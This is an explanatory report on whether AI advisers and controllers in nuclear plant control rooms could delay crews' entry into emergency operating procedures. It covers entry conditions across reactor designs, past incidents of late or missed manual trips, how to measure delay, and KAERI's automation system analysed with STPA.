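# Keeping AI in nuclear control rooms from delaying emergency operating procedures

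## How a control room moves from normal operation to emergency procedures

Operators run a nuclear power plant from a control room, and nearly everything they do there follows a written procedure. Normal operating procedures cover starting the reactor, changing its power and shutting it down. Abnormal operating procedures (AOPs) cover faults that are not yet emergencies, such as a failed pump or a small leak. Emergency operating procedures (EOPs) apply after a reactor trip (the rapid shutdown of the nuclear chain reaction) or when the plant meets other predefined conditions. A reading or event that requires the crew to start a particular procedure is called an entry condition.

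Companies and laboratories are building AI tools that advise operators or control equipment themselves during normal and abnormal operation. In 2023, researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) called for a check on anything in such automation that could "prevent or delay entry" into the emergency procedures. How serious this concern is depends on what triggers entry and how much of the response happens before operators act.

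### The reactor and its automatic defences

Most power reactors are pressurized water reactors. Pumps drive water through the core at roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300 °C. The water circulates in a closed coolant loop, flowing from the reactor vessel through a steam generator and then a pump, which returns it to the vessel. A steam generator is a tall vessel holding thousands of narrow tubes. Reactor coolant inside the tubes boils a separate supply of water outside them, and that steam drives the turbine. Only the tube walls separate the radioactive water from the clean steam, so a broken tube is an accident that crews rehearse often.

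The pressurizer, a tank partly full of water with steam above it, is attached to one loop. Heaters in the tank raise the pressure of the whole loop, and a cold spray lowers it. The crew usually judges how much coolant the loop holds by the water level in the pressurizer. Charging pumps continuously feed water into the loop, while a letdown line draws some off for cleaning. A controller adjusts the charging flow to keep the pressurizer level on target, so charging flow is among the first readings to rise when the loop leaks.

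The reactor protection system is separate from the ordinary control equipment described above, and rules limit how much a fault in that equipment can affect it. In a common arrangement, four independent channels measure each important quantity, such as pressurizer pressure, coolant flow or steam generator level, and the system trips the reactor when readings from any two of the four pass the limit. It cuts power to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core under their own weight and absorb neutrons. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand.

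A trip ends the chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power and after a few hours about 1 percent. The core must therefore stay covered with water. If the loop is losing coolant, the safety injection system pumps in water containing boron, a neutron absorber. The system starts automatically on signs such as low pressurizer pressure or high pressure in the containment building, and operators can also start it manually.

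The most urgent actions in a pressurized water reactor don't depend on operators starting a procedure, but all the later steps do. These are checking that the automatic systems worked, manually starting any that failed, finding and isolating the leak or broken tube, and cooling the plant down.

### Who decides

In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules allow only licensed operators to use the controls that directly change reactor power, according to the summary in the NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021). The rules also require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the plant is running. Other equipment that might affect reactor power may be operated only with that operator's knowledge and consent, and anyone who directs the operators must hold a senior licence.

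In a typical American crew, a shift manager has overall charge and a control room supervisor reads the emergency procedure aloud step by step. Two operators, one on the reactor side and one on the steam and turbine side, carry out the steps and report what they see. A shift technical advisor, an engineering post created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, leaves the individual steps to the others and watches the overall state of the plant. The supervisor normally announces the move into an emergency procedure, but any licensed operator may trip the reactor without asking permission.

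### From abnormal to emergency

A figure in *Introduction to Emergency Response Procedures* (1984), a training text for one plant, separates situations that need corrective action but no reactor trip or safety injection from those that have required either. In the second case, the crew uses a different set of procedures, some for recovering from particular accidents and others for restoring a lost safety function.

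A crew is often already using an AOP when it enters the EOPs. If the coolant loop leaks while the reactor is at power, for example, the crew opens the AOP for coolant leakage, compares the charging flow going in with the letdown coming out, raises charging or shuts off letdown, and looks for the source. If the pressurizer level keeps falling despite the extra water, the procedure requires the crew to trip the reactor, start safety injection and go to the first EOP. The same leak can therefore move from an AOP to an EOP within minutes if the plant can't keep up with it.

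Crews practise this transition in simulators, and the NRC tests them on it. The agency's targets for one type of licensing scenario are five to eight malfunctions, two to four of them abnormal events, along with one or two major transients and one or two EOPs that require substantial work from the crew.

### Why the procedures start from symptoms

Before 1979, most emergency procedures were written for specific accidents, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam line. The crew had to identify the accident before it could choose the right procedure.

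On March 28, 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater supply to its steam generators, and the reactor tripped within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, letting coolant drain out. Steam forming elsewhere in the loop pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there was high even though the reactor was losing coolant. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, so they cut back the safety injection that had started automatically. More than two hours passed before anyone shut off the leak, and about half the core melted. The protection system had worked, but the crew misdiagnosed the accident, and their procedures offered little help to operators who had made that mistake.

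After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry tied a crew's first actions to panel readings. A crew that sees a low water level responds to it, whatever the cause. By the summer of 1980, the owners of American boiling water reactors had generic guidelines of this kind, expressly "symptomatic" ones, in *Emergency Procedure Guidelines* (1980). Westinghouse, which designed many of the pressurized water reactors, took a little longer to make the change. Its early guidelines after the accident opened with Immediate Actions and Diagnostics. By September 1983, the opening document was titled Reactor Trip or Safety Injection, after the two events that lead a crew to use it.

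Crews still have to diagnose the fault, but they now do so after entering the emergency procedures. A crew with a broken steam generator tube, for example, still has to work out which steam generator it is in. If the diagnosis is wrong, the crew can use procedures for restoring cooling or pressure that do not depend on it. The drawback is that entry now depends on readings, so anything that changes the readings, or when somebody looks at them, can change when the crew enters the procedures.

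### Entry conditions in three designs

At Westinghouse plants, the emergency procedures begin with E-0. Under the generic guideline, *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1983), the crew enters E-0 if the reactor has tripped, or if there are symptoms that require a trip that has not happened. The signs of a trip are any lit reactor trip alarm, a rapid drop on the neutron instruments, or all control rods fully in with their "rod bottom" lights on. The guideline leaves a blank for the symptoms that require a trip, which each plant fills in with its own limits. One plant's version, *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* (1984), moves that list to an attachment. At Indian Point 2, a plant north of New York City that has since closed, Entergy's *Reactor Trip or Safety Injection* began the list with "overtemperature ΔT", a limit on how much the coolant may heat up as it crosses the core. The protection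 system continuously recalculates this limit from pressure and temperature. E-0 has separate entry conditions for safety injection, which follow the same pattern.

The entry conditions for E-0 also cover a trip that has not happened. The crew should enter E-0 while the reactor is still running if a limit has been passed and the protection system has failed to act, or if the crew ought to trip the reactor by hand.

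In all three documents, the crew uses E-0 to verify that the automatic protection systems responded properly, assess the plant, and identify the right recovery procedure. The crew first checks whether the reactor and turbine have tripped, whether the emergency electrical supplies have power, and whether safety injection is running or, if not, whether the plant needs it. If the plant has tripped and needs no injection, the crew moves to a milder procedure that holds the plant steady.

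In a **boiling water reactor**, water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine, so there is no pressurizer or steam generator. The vessel sits inside a containment space called the drywell, which connects to the suppression pool, a large pool of water that condenses escaping steam. Entry conditions are individual readings, and any one of them is enough to start a procedure. Under the 1980 guidelines, a crew started the procedure for controlling water level after low level in the vessel, high pressure in the drywell, or an isolation, meaning the automatic closing of valves that seal off the reactor. One American plant set the first two limits at 12.5 inches on its level scale and 1.69 pounds per square inch of drywell pressure. Another chose 9 inches and 2.5 pounds per square inch, and added a condition for a failed shutdown, which is met when the plant requires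 a trip and either reactor power is still above 3 percent or the crew cannot tell what it is.

Only some of these readings go with a reactor trip. For example, a relief valve leaking steam into the suppression pool can warm it to its limit, typically near 95 °F, and the crew then enters the containment procedure with the reactor still at full power. Under later guidelines from the Boiling Water Reactor Owners' Group (BWROG), the crew enters a procedure "whenever a defined entry condition occurs", and returns to the start of a procedure it is already using if a new entry condition occurs.

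Entering an emergency operating procedure is a fairly ordinary act. If the drywell coolers fail while the reactor is at power, drywell temperature and pressure rise, the reactor trips, and the emergency cooling systems start, yet there may be no emergency. Under the guidelines, entering a procedure does not prove that an emergency exists, and the crew exits once it establishes that there is none. The designers of the procedures preferred crews to enter too often rather than too late.

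The APR1400 is a large Korean pressurized water reactor that descends from the designs of the American firm Combustion Engineering and operates in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Its emergency procedures begin with the reactor trip. The crew first carries out the standard post-trip actions, a fixed series of checks on the plant's safety functions: whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether vital equipment has electrical power, whether the coolant loop has enough water at the right pressure, whether heat is leaving the core, and what conditions are like inside containment. After these checks, the crew follows the diagnostic actions, a flowchart that leads to a recovery procedure. An uncomplicated trip has its own procedure. If the signs fit one known accident, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam generator tube, the crew uses the procedure for that accident. If they fit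 none, or more than one, the crew uses a functional recovery procedure and works on whichever safety functions are failing.

The difference between the designs matters for any AI tool that runs before an emergency. In the APR1400, and usually in a Westinghouse plant, operators enter the emergency procedures when the reactor trips, which is hard to miss because it sets off alarms throughout the control room. In a boiling water reactor, a single reading past its limit can require entry while the plant otherwise runs normally, so someone has to notice it.

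### Two scales of automation

People who write about AI in control rooms place tools on one of two scales, which are easy to confuse. The older one, from the NRC's guidelines for reviewing control room design (NUREG-0700), has five levels and sorts automation by how the work is divided between machine and operator. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* that they adapted it from a scheme by Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation. The newer scale, from the NRC's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, also has five levels, which the agency calls "notional". It sorts uses of AI by how much the human still decides and by whether the AI could affect plant safety or control. Han and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors Review of AI-Based Autonomous Operation in Nuclear Power Plants*, compare the two scales roughly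 as follows.

| NUREG-0700 level | Division of work | NRC AI level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Operators do every task | 0. AI not used | None |
| 2. Shared operation | Automation does some tasks, operators do others | 1. Insight | Guidance, optimization or office work that would not affect plant safety or control |
| 3. Operation by consent | Automation acts when operators direct it; they monitor closely and approve | 2. Collaboration | Recommends actions that could affect safety or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
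| 4. Operation by exception | Automation runs on its own except in specified situations; operators approve critical decisions | 3. Operation | Decides and acts under human oversight |
| 5. Autonomous operation | Automation does everything; operators monitor, and back it up where they can | 4. Fully autonomous | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on people |

The rows of the table match less closely than they appear to. Under "operation by consent" the machine moves the valve once the operator agrees, while under "collaboration" the operator moves it. Han and Kim point out another mismatch at the top of the scales, where only the older scale still includes a person who watches and can step in.

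The reactor protection system best shows the difference between the two scales. It acts without anyone's permission, and operators cannot normally switch it off, which fits level 5 of the older scale. On the newer scale it is at level 0, because it contains no AI. Nuclear plants already use highly automated systems, but learned behaviour is new to them. The NRC makes the same distinction between a protection system, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and an autonomous system, which learns from training data when to act and what to do.

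A tool can also change levels of automation. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues give the example of a computerized procedure that normally runs through a series of steps and then stops for the operator. The operator can switch it to a lower level to control each step personally. A system might run at level 4 during normal operation and at level 1 after a trip.

Both scales are still in use. The latest revision of NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), does not list the automation section among those it updates. Since an executive order of September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the two terms refer to the same systems.

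Existing American plants cannot operate at the top level of either scale. The NRC's 2021 paper concluded that the operator rules, on their face, exclude a design that runs without licensed operators. The agency wrote that paper to prepare Part 53, a separate licensing rule for newer reactor designs, which it finalized in 2026, according to ANS's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*.

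### What AI does in plants now

The most widely available AI tool for American plants finds documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon, a California company, launched its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for the US fleet on August 20, 2026. NIVA answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. It also searches records of past operating experience by meaning, so an engineer with an odd pump vibration can find similar cases that other plants described in different words. Plants tried it for six months before the launch, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. The company's earlier product, in place at California's Diablo Canyon plant since 2024, works with a plant's own procedures and maintenance history.

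NIVA belongs at or near level 1 (insight). A wrong answer could mislead an engineer, but it would have to pass through other people, usually over a good deal of time, before it affected the plant. A troubleshooting assistant, which Atomic Canyon planned to pilot before the end of 2026, would be somewhat closer to the abnormal procedures, depending on who uses it and when.

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory announced in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* that a team from the laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue University had automatically adjusted the power of Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, from Idaho. A cloud service in Virginia linked the reactor in Indiana to the modelling computers in Idaho. The team first used an automatic control loop, then gave it more autonomy with a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial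 and error which actions bring the best results. The model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system moved one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand. The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout.

That is roughly level 3 on the NRC's scale, since the machine decided and acted while people watched. But PUR-1 is an unusual reactor. It dates from 1962, switched to digital control in 2019, and in 2025 was the only facility with an NRC licence for a fully digital safety and control system, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Purdue’s research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025). It runs at very low power in an open pool, with no pressurizer, steam generator or safety injection. Small reactors have also run without constant attention before. In 2021, NRC staff looked abroad for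 an autonomous power reactor to compare and found none, but they noted that Canada licenses the 20-kilowatt SLOWPOKE-2 reactor at its Royal Military College to run unattended in automatic mode. The Purdue test is good evidence that a learned controller can hold a small reactor steady over a long-distance link, but it involved no leak, no trip and no crew deciding whether to change procedures.

Unlike NIVA and the Purdue controller, the tools that could delay an emergency procedure take live readings from a commercial plant and either advise the crew on what is happening or operate the equipment themselves. If the coolant loop leaked, NIVA could find reports of similar leaks at other plants. A real-time adviser would either identify the leak or miss it while the pressurizer level was falling. A real-time controller would already have changed the charging flow.

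## What counts as a delay in entering emergency procedures

A crew is late into an emergency procedure if it starts the procedure after the plant has already met the entry conditions. The size of the delay is a subtraction:

delay = time of entry − time the plant first met the entry conditions

If a leak takes the pressurizer level past a plant's limit for a manual trip at 2:10 and the supervisor opens E-0 at 2:14, the delay is four minutes. No crew can eliminate the delay, because somebody has to see the reading, believe it and announce the procedure. The fair test of an AI tool is therefore how much it lengthens or shortens the delay the same crew would have had without it.

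Other problems can also slow the response to an emergency. An equipment fault, such as a failed sensor or breaker, can delay an automatic trip. A crew can enter the procedures on time but then spend an hour working out what is wrong, choose the recovery procedure for the wrong accident, or carry out the right steps slowly. All of these can do harm, but a rule about when AI must hand over to the emergency procedures would not fix them.

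Slow diagnosis is probably the easiest to confuse with late entry. The emergency procedures start from symptoms, so a crew can be in the right one within a minute and still not know what is wrong with the plant. By contrast, a crew that opens an AOP when the plant has already met the conditions for an EOP is both in the wrong procedure and late entering the right one, and the delay grows until it switches to the EOP.

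A late manual trip is harder to separate from late entry, because the link between them differs by plant. At a Westinghouse plant, a symptom that requires a trip is itself an entry condition for E-0, so a crew that hesitates over the trip usually enters the procedure late too. The APR1400's emergency procedures begin with the trip. If its crew trips the reactor ten minutes late and then opens the procedures at once, the formula gives a delay of zero despite the lost ten minutes. Comparisons between designs should therefore measure delay from the moment a trip was required.

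### How much delay a plant can absorb

Whether a four-minute delay matters depends on the time margin, which is the time available for an action minus the time the crew needs for it:

time margin = time available − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

In an example with invented numbers, the crew has 30 minutes from the moment the plant meets the entry conditions to restore cooling before the core is damaged. It needs 3 minutes to notice the reading, 5 to decide to enter the procedure and 12 to carry out the steps, a total of 20 minutes, which leaves a margin of 10. By the first formula, the crew's ordinary delay is 8 minutes, which the 20 already include. An AI tool that adds 6 minutes to the delay leaves 4 minutes of margin, but one that adds 12 makes the crew finish 2 minutes too late.

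Engineers usually calculate the time available with a computer model of the plant. In one analysis published by the NRC, they used the program RELAP5 to estimate how long operators have for several manual actions, such as starting the auxiliary feedwater pumps after a small or medium loss of coolant. Estimates of the time needed come from operators. For example, NRC guidance on manual actions after a fire called for timed demonstrations in which operators perform the actions as far as they can. An American standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants should calculate, validate and track such times.

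Analysts differ on when to start timing. In Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, the time window runs from the reactor trip to the outcome the crew is trying to prevent, and the wait for the cue is a separate term. Separating the wait makes it easier to see that a late cue reduces the margin even if the crew responds just as quickly.

On March 28, 2010, a cable fault at H. B. Robinson, a pressurized water reactor in South Carolina, started a fire, cut power to part of the plant and caused an automatic reactor trip. One of the station battery chargers lost power. The batteries were rated for one hour, so the emergency procedure required the crew to restart the chargers within 30 minutes. According to the NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), this charger was off for 39 minutes because the control room supervisor did not know that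 an operator was free to restart it. The crew had entered the procedure promptly and the delay came afterward, but entering late would have drained the same batteries. If the crew had entered 22 minutes later and worked at the same pace, the charger would have been off for 61 minutes, longer than the batteries' rating.

### When entry depends on a person

After an automatic trip, the cue to enter emergency procedures is hard to miss. Robinson's crew started two charging pumps, as those procedures direct, about a minute after the reactor tripped. The crew also had little to decide under the plant's procedures. When the NRC reviewed them in 1994, the main entry condition was a reactor trip or safety injection, and crews could enter only three other emergency procedures directly.

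The crew's trouble came afterwards. The seals that keep coolant from leaking out along the shafts of the reactor coolant pumps have two sources of cooling. A valve had closed and stopped one of them, and nobody noticed for 39 minutes. Six minutes after an operator reopened the valve, the other source ran dry because an automatic changeover to a larger tank had failed. NRC analysts assumed that the seals would be damaged after about 20 minutes without cooling from both sources. They put the chance of core damage, given an event like this one, at about 4 in 100,000, which was high enough to justify a larger inspection, but none of that risk came from late entry.

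The crew has to use more judgement when a trip is required but has not happened. Some of the symptoms on a plant's list are limits that the protection system also monitors, so it can still trip the reactor if the crew misses one. Others trigger no automatic trip, or trigger one only later, so the crew has to connect a reading with a rule it may not have used for years.

An AOP that isn't working raises a similar problem. During a leak, the crew must trip the reactor if the pressurizer level keeps falling despite the extra water, and two competent supervisors could disagree by several minutes about when that condition is met. Anyone measuring the delay in a simulator has to define that moment in advance, for instance as when charging flow is at its maximum and the level is still falling.

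Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, warn that starting an AOP late or by mistake can let a fault grow into an emergency. They list missing one alarm among many and misjudging the time left as likely errors. Their proposed AI display compares current readings with the entry conditions of candidate AOPs and shows a "trip margin time", the time left before the plant trips. The time margin in the formula above is different because it also subtracts the time the crew needs. The paper describes the display's design but does not establish how much faster crews would be with it.

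The extreme case of delay is never entering the EOP. In a study of whether to automate an emergency task that crews perform by hand, the NRC listed failure to enter the required EOP as an important contributor to core damage frequency.

### Startup and shutdown

Operators have less automatic backup when a plant is starting up or shutting down. At Crystal River 3, a pressurized water reactor in Florida that has since closed, high-pressure injection started automatically when coolant pressure fell to about 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi). Operators lower the pressure on purpose during a planned cooldown, so they had to bypass the 1,500 psi signal first, and an alarm went off at 1,640 psi if they had not yet done so. According to the NRC (1992), injection could still start automatically during the bypass if coolant pressure fell below 500 psi or pressure in the reactor building rose above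 4 psi.

Westinghouse plants also block some reactor trips at low power, including those for low voltage or low frequency at the coolant pumps. The trip for very low water level in a steam generator stays active during startup.

Once the reactor has shut down, the crew no longer has the clearest cue for entering E-0, a reactor trip. The control rods stay fully inserted, which E-0 lists as one sign of a trip, so that sign no longer shows that a trip has just happened. A delay in entering E-0 is therefore meaningful only in the plant states the procedure covers. In a cold plant, a common danger is losing the pumps that remove decay heat, and crews generally respond with abnormal or shutdown procedures.

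On April 16, 2013, Nine Mile Point 1, a boiling water reactor in New York State, lost all shutdown cooling while it was down for refuelling. The water was less than two hours from boiling. The NRC blamed inadequate procedures for restoring equipment after an unexpected loss of control power. The operators restored cooling in time. Starting the response late in such a case would not count as delayed entry into an EOP, but it would reduce the time available in the same way.

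Developers of autonomous control are interested in this period because it is laborious. In *Re-exploration of pretrained artificial intelligence model for a nuclear power plant*, Kim, Yang and Lee (2020) note that operators do everything by hand between cold shutdown and hot standby, the state in which the plant is hot but the reactor is not producing power. Starting up or shutting down takes more than 20 hours, and they attribute 18 percent of the unintended shutdowns during these operations to human error. Their diagram of the shutdown sequence includes a step for bypassing protection signals. In a simulator, they trained a reinforcement learning agent to hold pressurizer pressure near a target by moving the charging and letdown valves, then used it in one part of a startup. A system that extended this to the whole sequence would run the plant while some protection signals were bypassed.

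### Late and missed responses without AI

Clear examples of late EOP entry are hard to find. Plant computers record the time of a trip to the second, but event reports often leave out when the supervisor opened a procedure. Three cases come close, but each departs from the definition in a different way.

The Crystal River case began at about 2:50 a.m. on December 8, 1991, during a startup at roughly 10 percent power. A valve that sprays cool water into the pressurizer stuck partly open, while its light on the panel showed it closed. Pressure in the coolant loop began to fall, and a low-pressure alarm sounded at 2:53. Meyer, who served on the team that analysed the crew's actions, found in *Trip Report* (1992) that the operators suspected the coolant was cooling down and withdrew control rods to add heat. They searched for leaks and found none. They did not consult the procedure for the alarm,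 which would have been little help because it was written for a fault that would show on the panel.

The reactor tripped automatically at 3:09, sixteen minutes after the alarm, and the crew entered the reactor trip procedure immediately. Pressure kept falling. At 3:12 an operator bypassed the automatic start of high-pressure injection, expecting the crew to regain control soon. The operator announced the bypass, but the supervisors did not acknowledge it. The bypass lasted a little over six minutes, until a manager observing the startup questioned it and the operator removed it. By then, plant conditions already required injection, and the two trains of equipment started 12 and 16 seconds late.

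The crew then entered the procedure for safety injection. Crystal River called this an abnormal procedure, but it falls under the NRC's definition of an EOP. One of its steps was to close a second valve in the spray line, which would have ended the problem. The crew left the procedure before reaching that step and did not close the valve until 3:54, at the observing manager's suggestion. The core remained adequately cooled throughout. The NRC found four apparent violations, including one for the bypass and one for the missed step.

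The harm was small, but the crew came close to a real delay. Pressure was falling by about 12 psi a minute when the operator removed the bypass. If the bypass had stayed in place and pressure had kept falling at that rate, it would have crossed the procedure's entry value of 1,500 psi four or five minutes later. No automatic injection would have alerted the crew, so entry would have depended on somebody reading the gauge. The operators also told inspectors that the bypass had felt much shorter than six minutes, which is a good reason to measure delays from plant records.

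The crew at Hanbit 1 in South Korea did not trip the reactor when the rules required it. On May 10, 2019, during a test of the control rods at low power, an operator withdrew a group of rods and power jumped to 18 percent, above the 5 percent limit that required an immediate shutdown. According to *Auxiliary feedwater system actuation and manual reactor trip due to careless withdrawal*, an event report kept by the Dutch archive Laka, the operator quickly pushed the rods back in, which brought power down to zero, but did not open the trip breakers. The manual trip came about 11 hours later. The report attributes the event to a skipped briefing at the change of shift and a poor understanding of the rule. It records no effect on plant safety and no release of radiation. Nuclear Engineering International's *Serious nuclear safety violation under investigation in South Korea* adds that, according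 to the regulator's initial findings, a person without the required licence had handled the rods.

In June 2016, the crew at Grand Gulf, a boiling water reactor in Mississippi, did not trip the reactor when required, and a monitoring system eventually tripped it. The turbine's control valves were closing and opening too far, and reactor power swung between 63 and 76 percent. Since an instability at another plant in 1988, operators of boiling water reactors had orders to shut down promptly if power swung by 10 percent or more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grand Gulf* recounts that NRC inspectors found the crew did not realize the swings met that criterion.

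Hanbit and Grand Gulf were primarily late or missed manual trips. Each also counts as delayed entry only if the plant's emergency procedures listed the limit in question as an entry condition. All the cases are on record because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often crews are late. They do suggest that unaided crews are weakest before a trip, when only people are applying the rule. Delays there ran up to 11 hours. At Crystal River and Robinson, operators were in the procedures almost as soon as the reactor had tripped, so a tool could save them very little time after the trip and could easily delay them. An AI tool has more room to help before a trip, but a crew that tends to miss the cue is also less likely to catch the tool's mistake.

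### Hard cases

A reading can pass its limit for a few seconds and then recover. Boiling water reactor crews must enter the emergency procedures whenever an entry condition occurs, so the delay is counted from that moment even if the reading has since returned to normal. If the crew never enters them, this is a missed entry, even though the plant may have lost no margin. Hanbit shows why missed entries and lost margin need to be recorded separately. Power was over the limit only briefly, but the requirement to shut down stayed in force for 11 hours.

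Crews enter emergency procedures based on instrument readings, so a false reading past the limit calls for entry just as a true one does. The crew can leave the procedures once it has established that nothing is wrong. It is worse if an instrument reads normal when the plant is not, because the crew has no cue to enter. By the formula the crew is not late, but the time available still shrinks. Mistakes about which readings are valid matter for AI in particular, because the display that Cho and Lee propose includes a check on signal validity. If such a check labelled a true reading as a sensor fault and the crew waited, the delay would count from the time of that reading.

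**Early entry.** A crew that enters a procedure before the plant meets the entry conditions has a negative delay. Crystal River's crew did this unintentionally. The entry conditions for its safety injection procedure included pressure below 1,500 psi but not the automatic start of injection, which was set to occur at a slightly higher pressure. Pressure never fell below 1,503 psi that night, so the crew never had to enter on pressure, but Meyer judged that it had followed the intent of the conditions. Early entry can cause an unnecessary shutdown, but it should not offset late entries. If a tool made one crew ten minutes early and another ten minutes late, the average delay would be zero, which would hide the second crew's late entry.

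**Readings held just short of the limit.** After injection had started that night, the operators at Crystal River deliberately kept pressure between 1,500 and 1,650 psi by hand for 23 minutes while they tried to understand the fault. An automatic controller could hold a reading just above its entry value before anyone knew there was a fault, and while it did, the formula would give a delay of zero. The count then has to start when the plant would have met the entry conditions if the controller had not held the reading up.

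## How automation could postpone entry

The warning about delayed entry came from engineers describing their own system, software that KAERI is developing to start up and shut down a nuclear plant. In *Study on Reactor Operation Automation System with AI based Program Application*, Bae, Hur and Koo (2023) explain how the software works and what could stop a regulator from licensing it.

### The KAERI system

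The system has three parts, which the developers call agents. The AI agent takes live readings from the plant's information system, works through the operating procedure and calculates what each piece of equipment should do. It uses a rule-based expert system, which applies if-then rules that engineers wrote from existing procedures and operating limits. The control agent passes the resulting commands to the plant's control system, which operates the local equipment. The database agent stores live plant data and the automation's history. The developers tested the main functions on an APR1400 simulator and rated the system's maturity at five to six on the nine-point technology readiness scale, roughly the stage of testing in a realistic environment.

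Most of this involves no machine learning. The learned part is a neural network that distinguishes nine abnormal states, with 98.4 percent accuracy on validation data. It is a convolutional network, a type best known for recognizing images, and receives plant data in three channels, much as a colour picture has three layers. The developers trained it on simulator data with 897 variables.

Bae and colleagues also used SHAP, a technique that calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output, to find which readings the network relied on. They caution that the top variables need not match the entry conditions of the AOPs, because SHAP picks out the variables that best separate one abnormal state from another. Those variables are a reasonable basis for identifying a fault, but identifying a fault differs from checking whether a reading has passed a limit.

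KAERI classifies the whole system as non-safety and allows it to act in normal and abnormal operation but not in an emergency. Even so, Bae and colleagues write that someone should evaluate whether an incorrect decision by the system could prevent or delay the crew's entry into the emergency procedures. They do not say how that might happen or how to test for it.

Their view of the system's safety role is somewhat unsettled. They argue that the AI stays outside licensing for now because it neither runs safety equipment nor makes major safety judgements. But they concede that its information may affect an operator's judgement, and that regulators would need evidence that the information had been verified. The second point matters more for delay, because a tool can make a crew late without controlling any safety equipment.

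### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Analysts use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to identify how giving, withholding or mistiming each control action could be unsafe. Older hazard analyses mostly start with a broken part and trace the consequences. STPA suits the delay problem because a controller can postpone an emergency procedure while working exactly as its designers intended.

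Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or damage. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. Every controller, human or machine, has a "process model", its picture of what the plant is doing.
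3. They take each control action and look for the contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. They work out why the unsafe action might happen. A sensor may mislead the controller, for instance, or the equipment may not carry out a correct command.

The third step covers in turn the four ways an action can be unsafe. Here is how it might look for the crew's action "start E-0" at a Westinghouse plant.

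| How the action goes wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The protection system fails to trip the reactor at a limit, and the crew stays in an AOP |
| Given when not needed | The crew trips a healthy plant after misreading a gauge |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The crew opens E-0 ten minutes after the pressurizer level required a trip |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The crew leaves E-0 before checking whether the plant needs safety injection |

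A full analysis would add rows for the automation's actions, such as raising the charging flow or asking the crew to take over. STPA requires analysts to always assume the worst case, so they may not drop an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists. Late entry therefore stays in the analysis even if the protection system would trip the reactor anyway.

The evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is encouraging but thin. VTT, a Finnish research centre, reviewed it in 2014. In one comparison on a real reactor design, only STPA found the scenario behind an accident that had already happened there, which the analysts did not know about. In another, on a shutdown system at Canada's Darlington plant, it found more hazards than the older analysis had, though none was particularly significant. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process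 Analysis at the NRC*, introduced 59 NRC staff to the method, and participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so this was not an independent test. The staff pointed out that STPA results depend on the analysts' competence and that the NRC had no guidance for reviewing such results.

### Two analyses of AI control

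KAERI applied STPA to its own project three years before the warning about delay. In *Application of STPA Methodology to Safety Analysis of Operation Automation System*, Kwon, Kim and Koo (2020) analysed an earlier prototype, which ran on a simulator of a three-loop pressurized water reactor. Written rules handled most of the procedure. Operators differ in how they manage pressure and temperature when forming the steam bubble in the pressurizer, so a recurrent neural network, which suits time-series data, handled that stage.

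The analysis lists four losses: injury, contamination, damaged equipment and lost electricity generation. Its five hazards are a radioactive release, an overheated reactor, equipment running beyond its limits, reactor shutdown and AI software failure. Its table of hazards and losses links reactor shutdown only to lost generation.

Listing reactor shutdown as a hazard makes sense for a power company, but STPA reverses each hazard to form a constraint, so this one becomes a rule that the reactor should not shut down. The list has no separate item for the opposite danger, a reactor still running after the plant has met the conditions for an emergency operating procedure (EOP). An analyst could reach that danger through "overheated reactor", but Kwon and colleagues examined only AI software failure in depth. Their published tables cover missing backup computers, inadequate testing, errors in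 training data, and a failed transfer from automatic to manual operation, for which the remedy is that the transfer must work and automatic operation must stop. The tables have no item for late entry into an EOP.

The choice of hazard probably explains the gap. The *STPA Handbook* warns against listing a component failure, such as "brake failure", as a hazard because doing so narrows the search too early. "AI software failure" has the same flaw. Software that holds the pressurizer level on target during a leak has not failed, so a search for failures would miss it. Kwon and colleagues presented their work as a pilot. One of the two works they cite for the table of requirements, *Hazard analysis process for autonomous vessels* (Kannos and Valdez Banda, 2019), is about ships.

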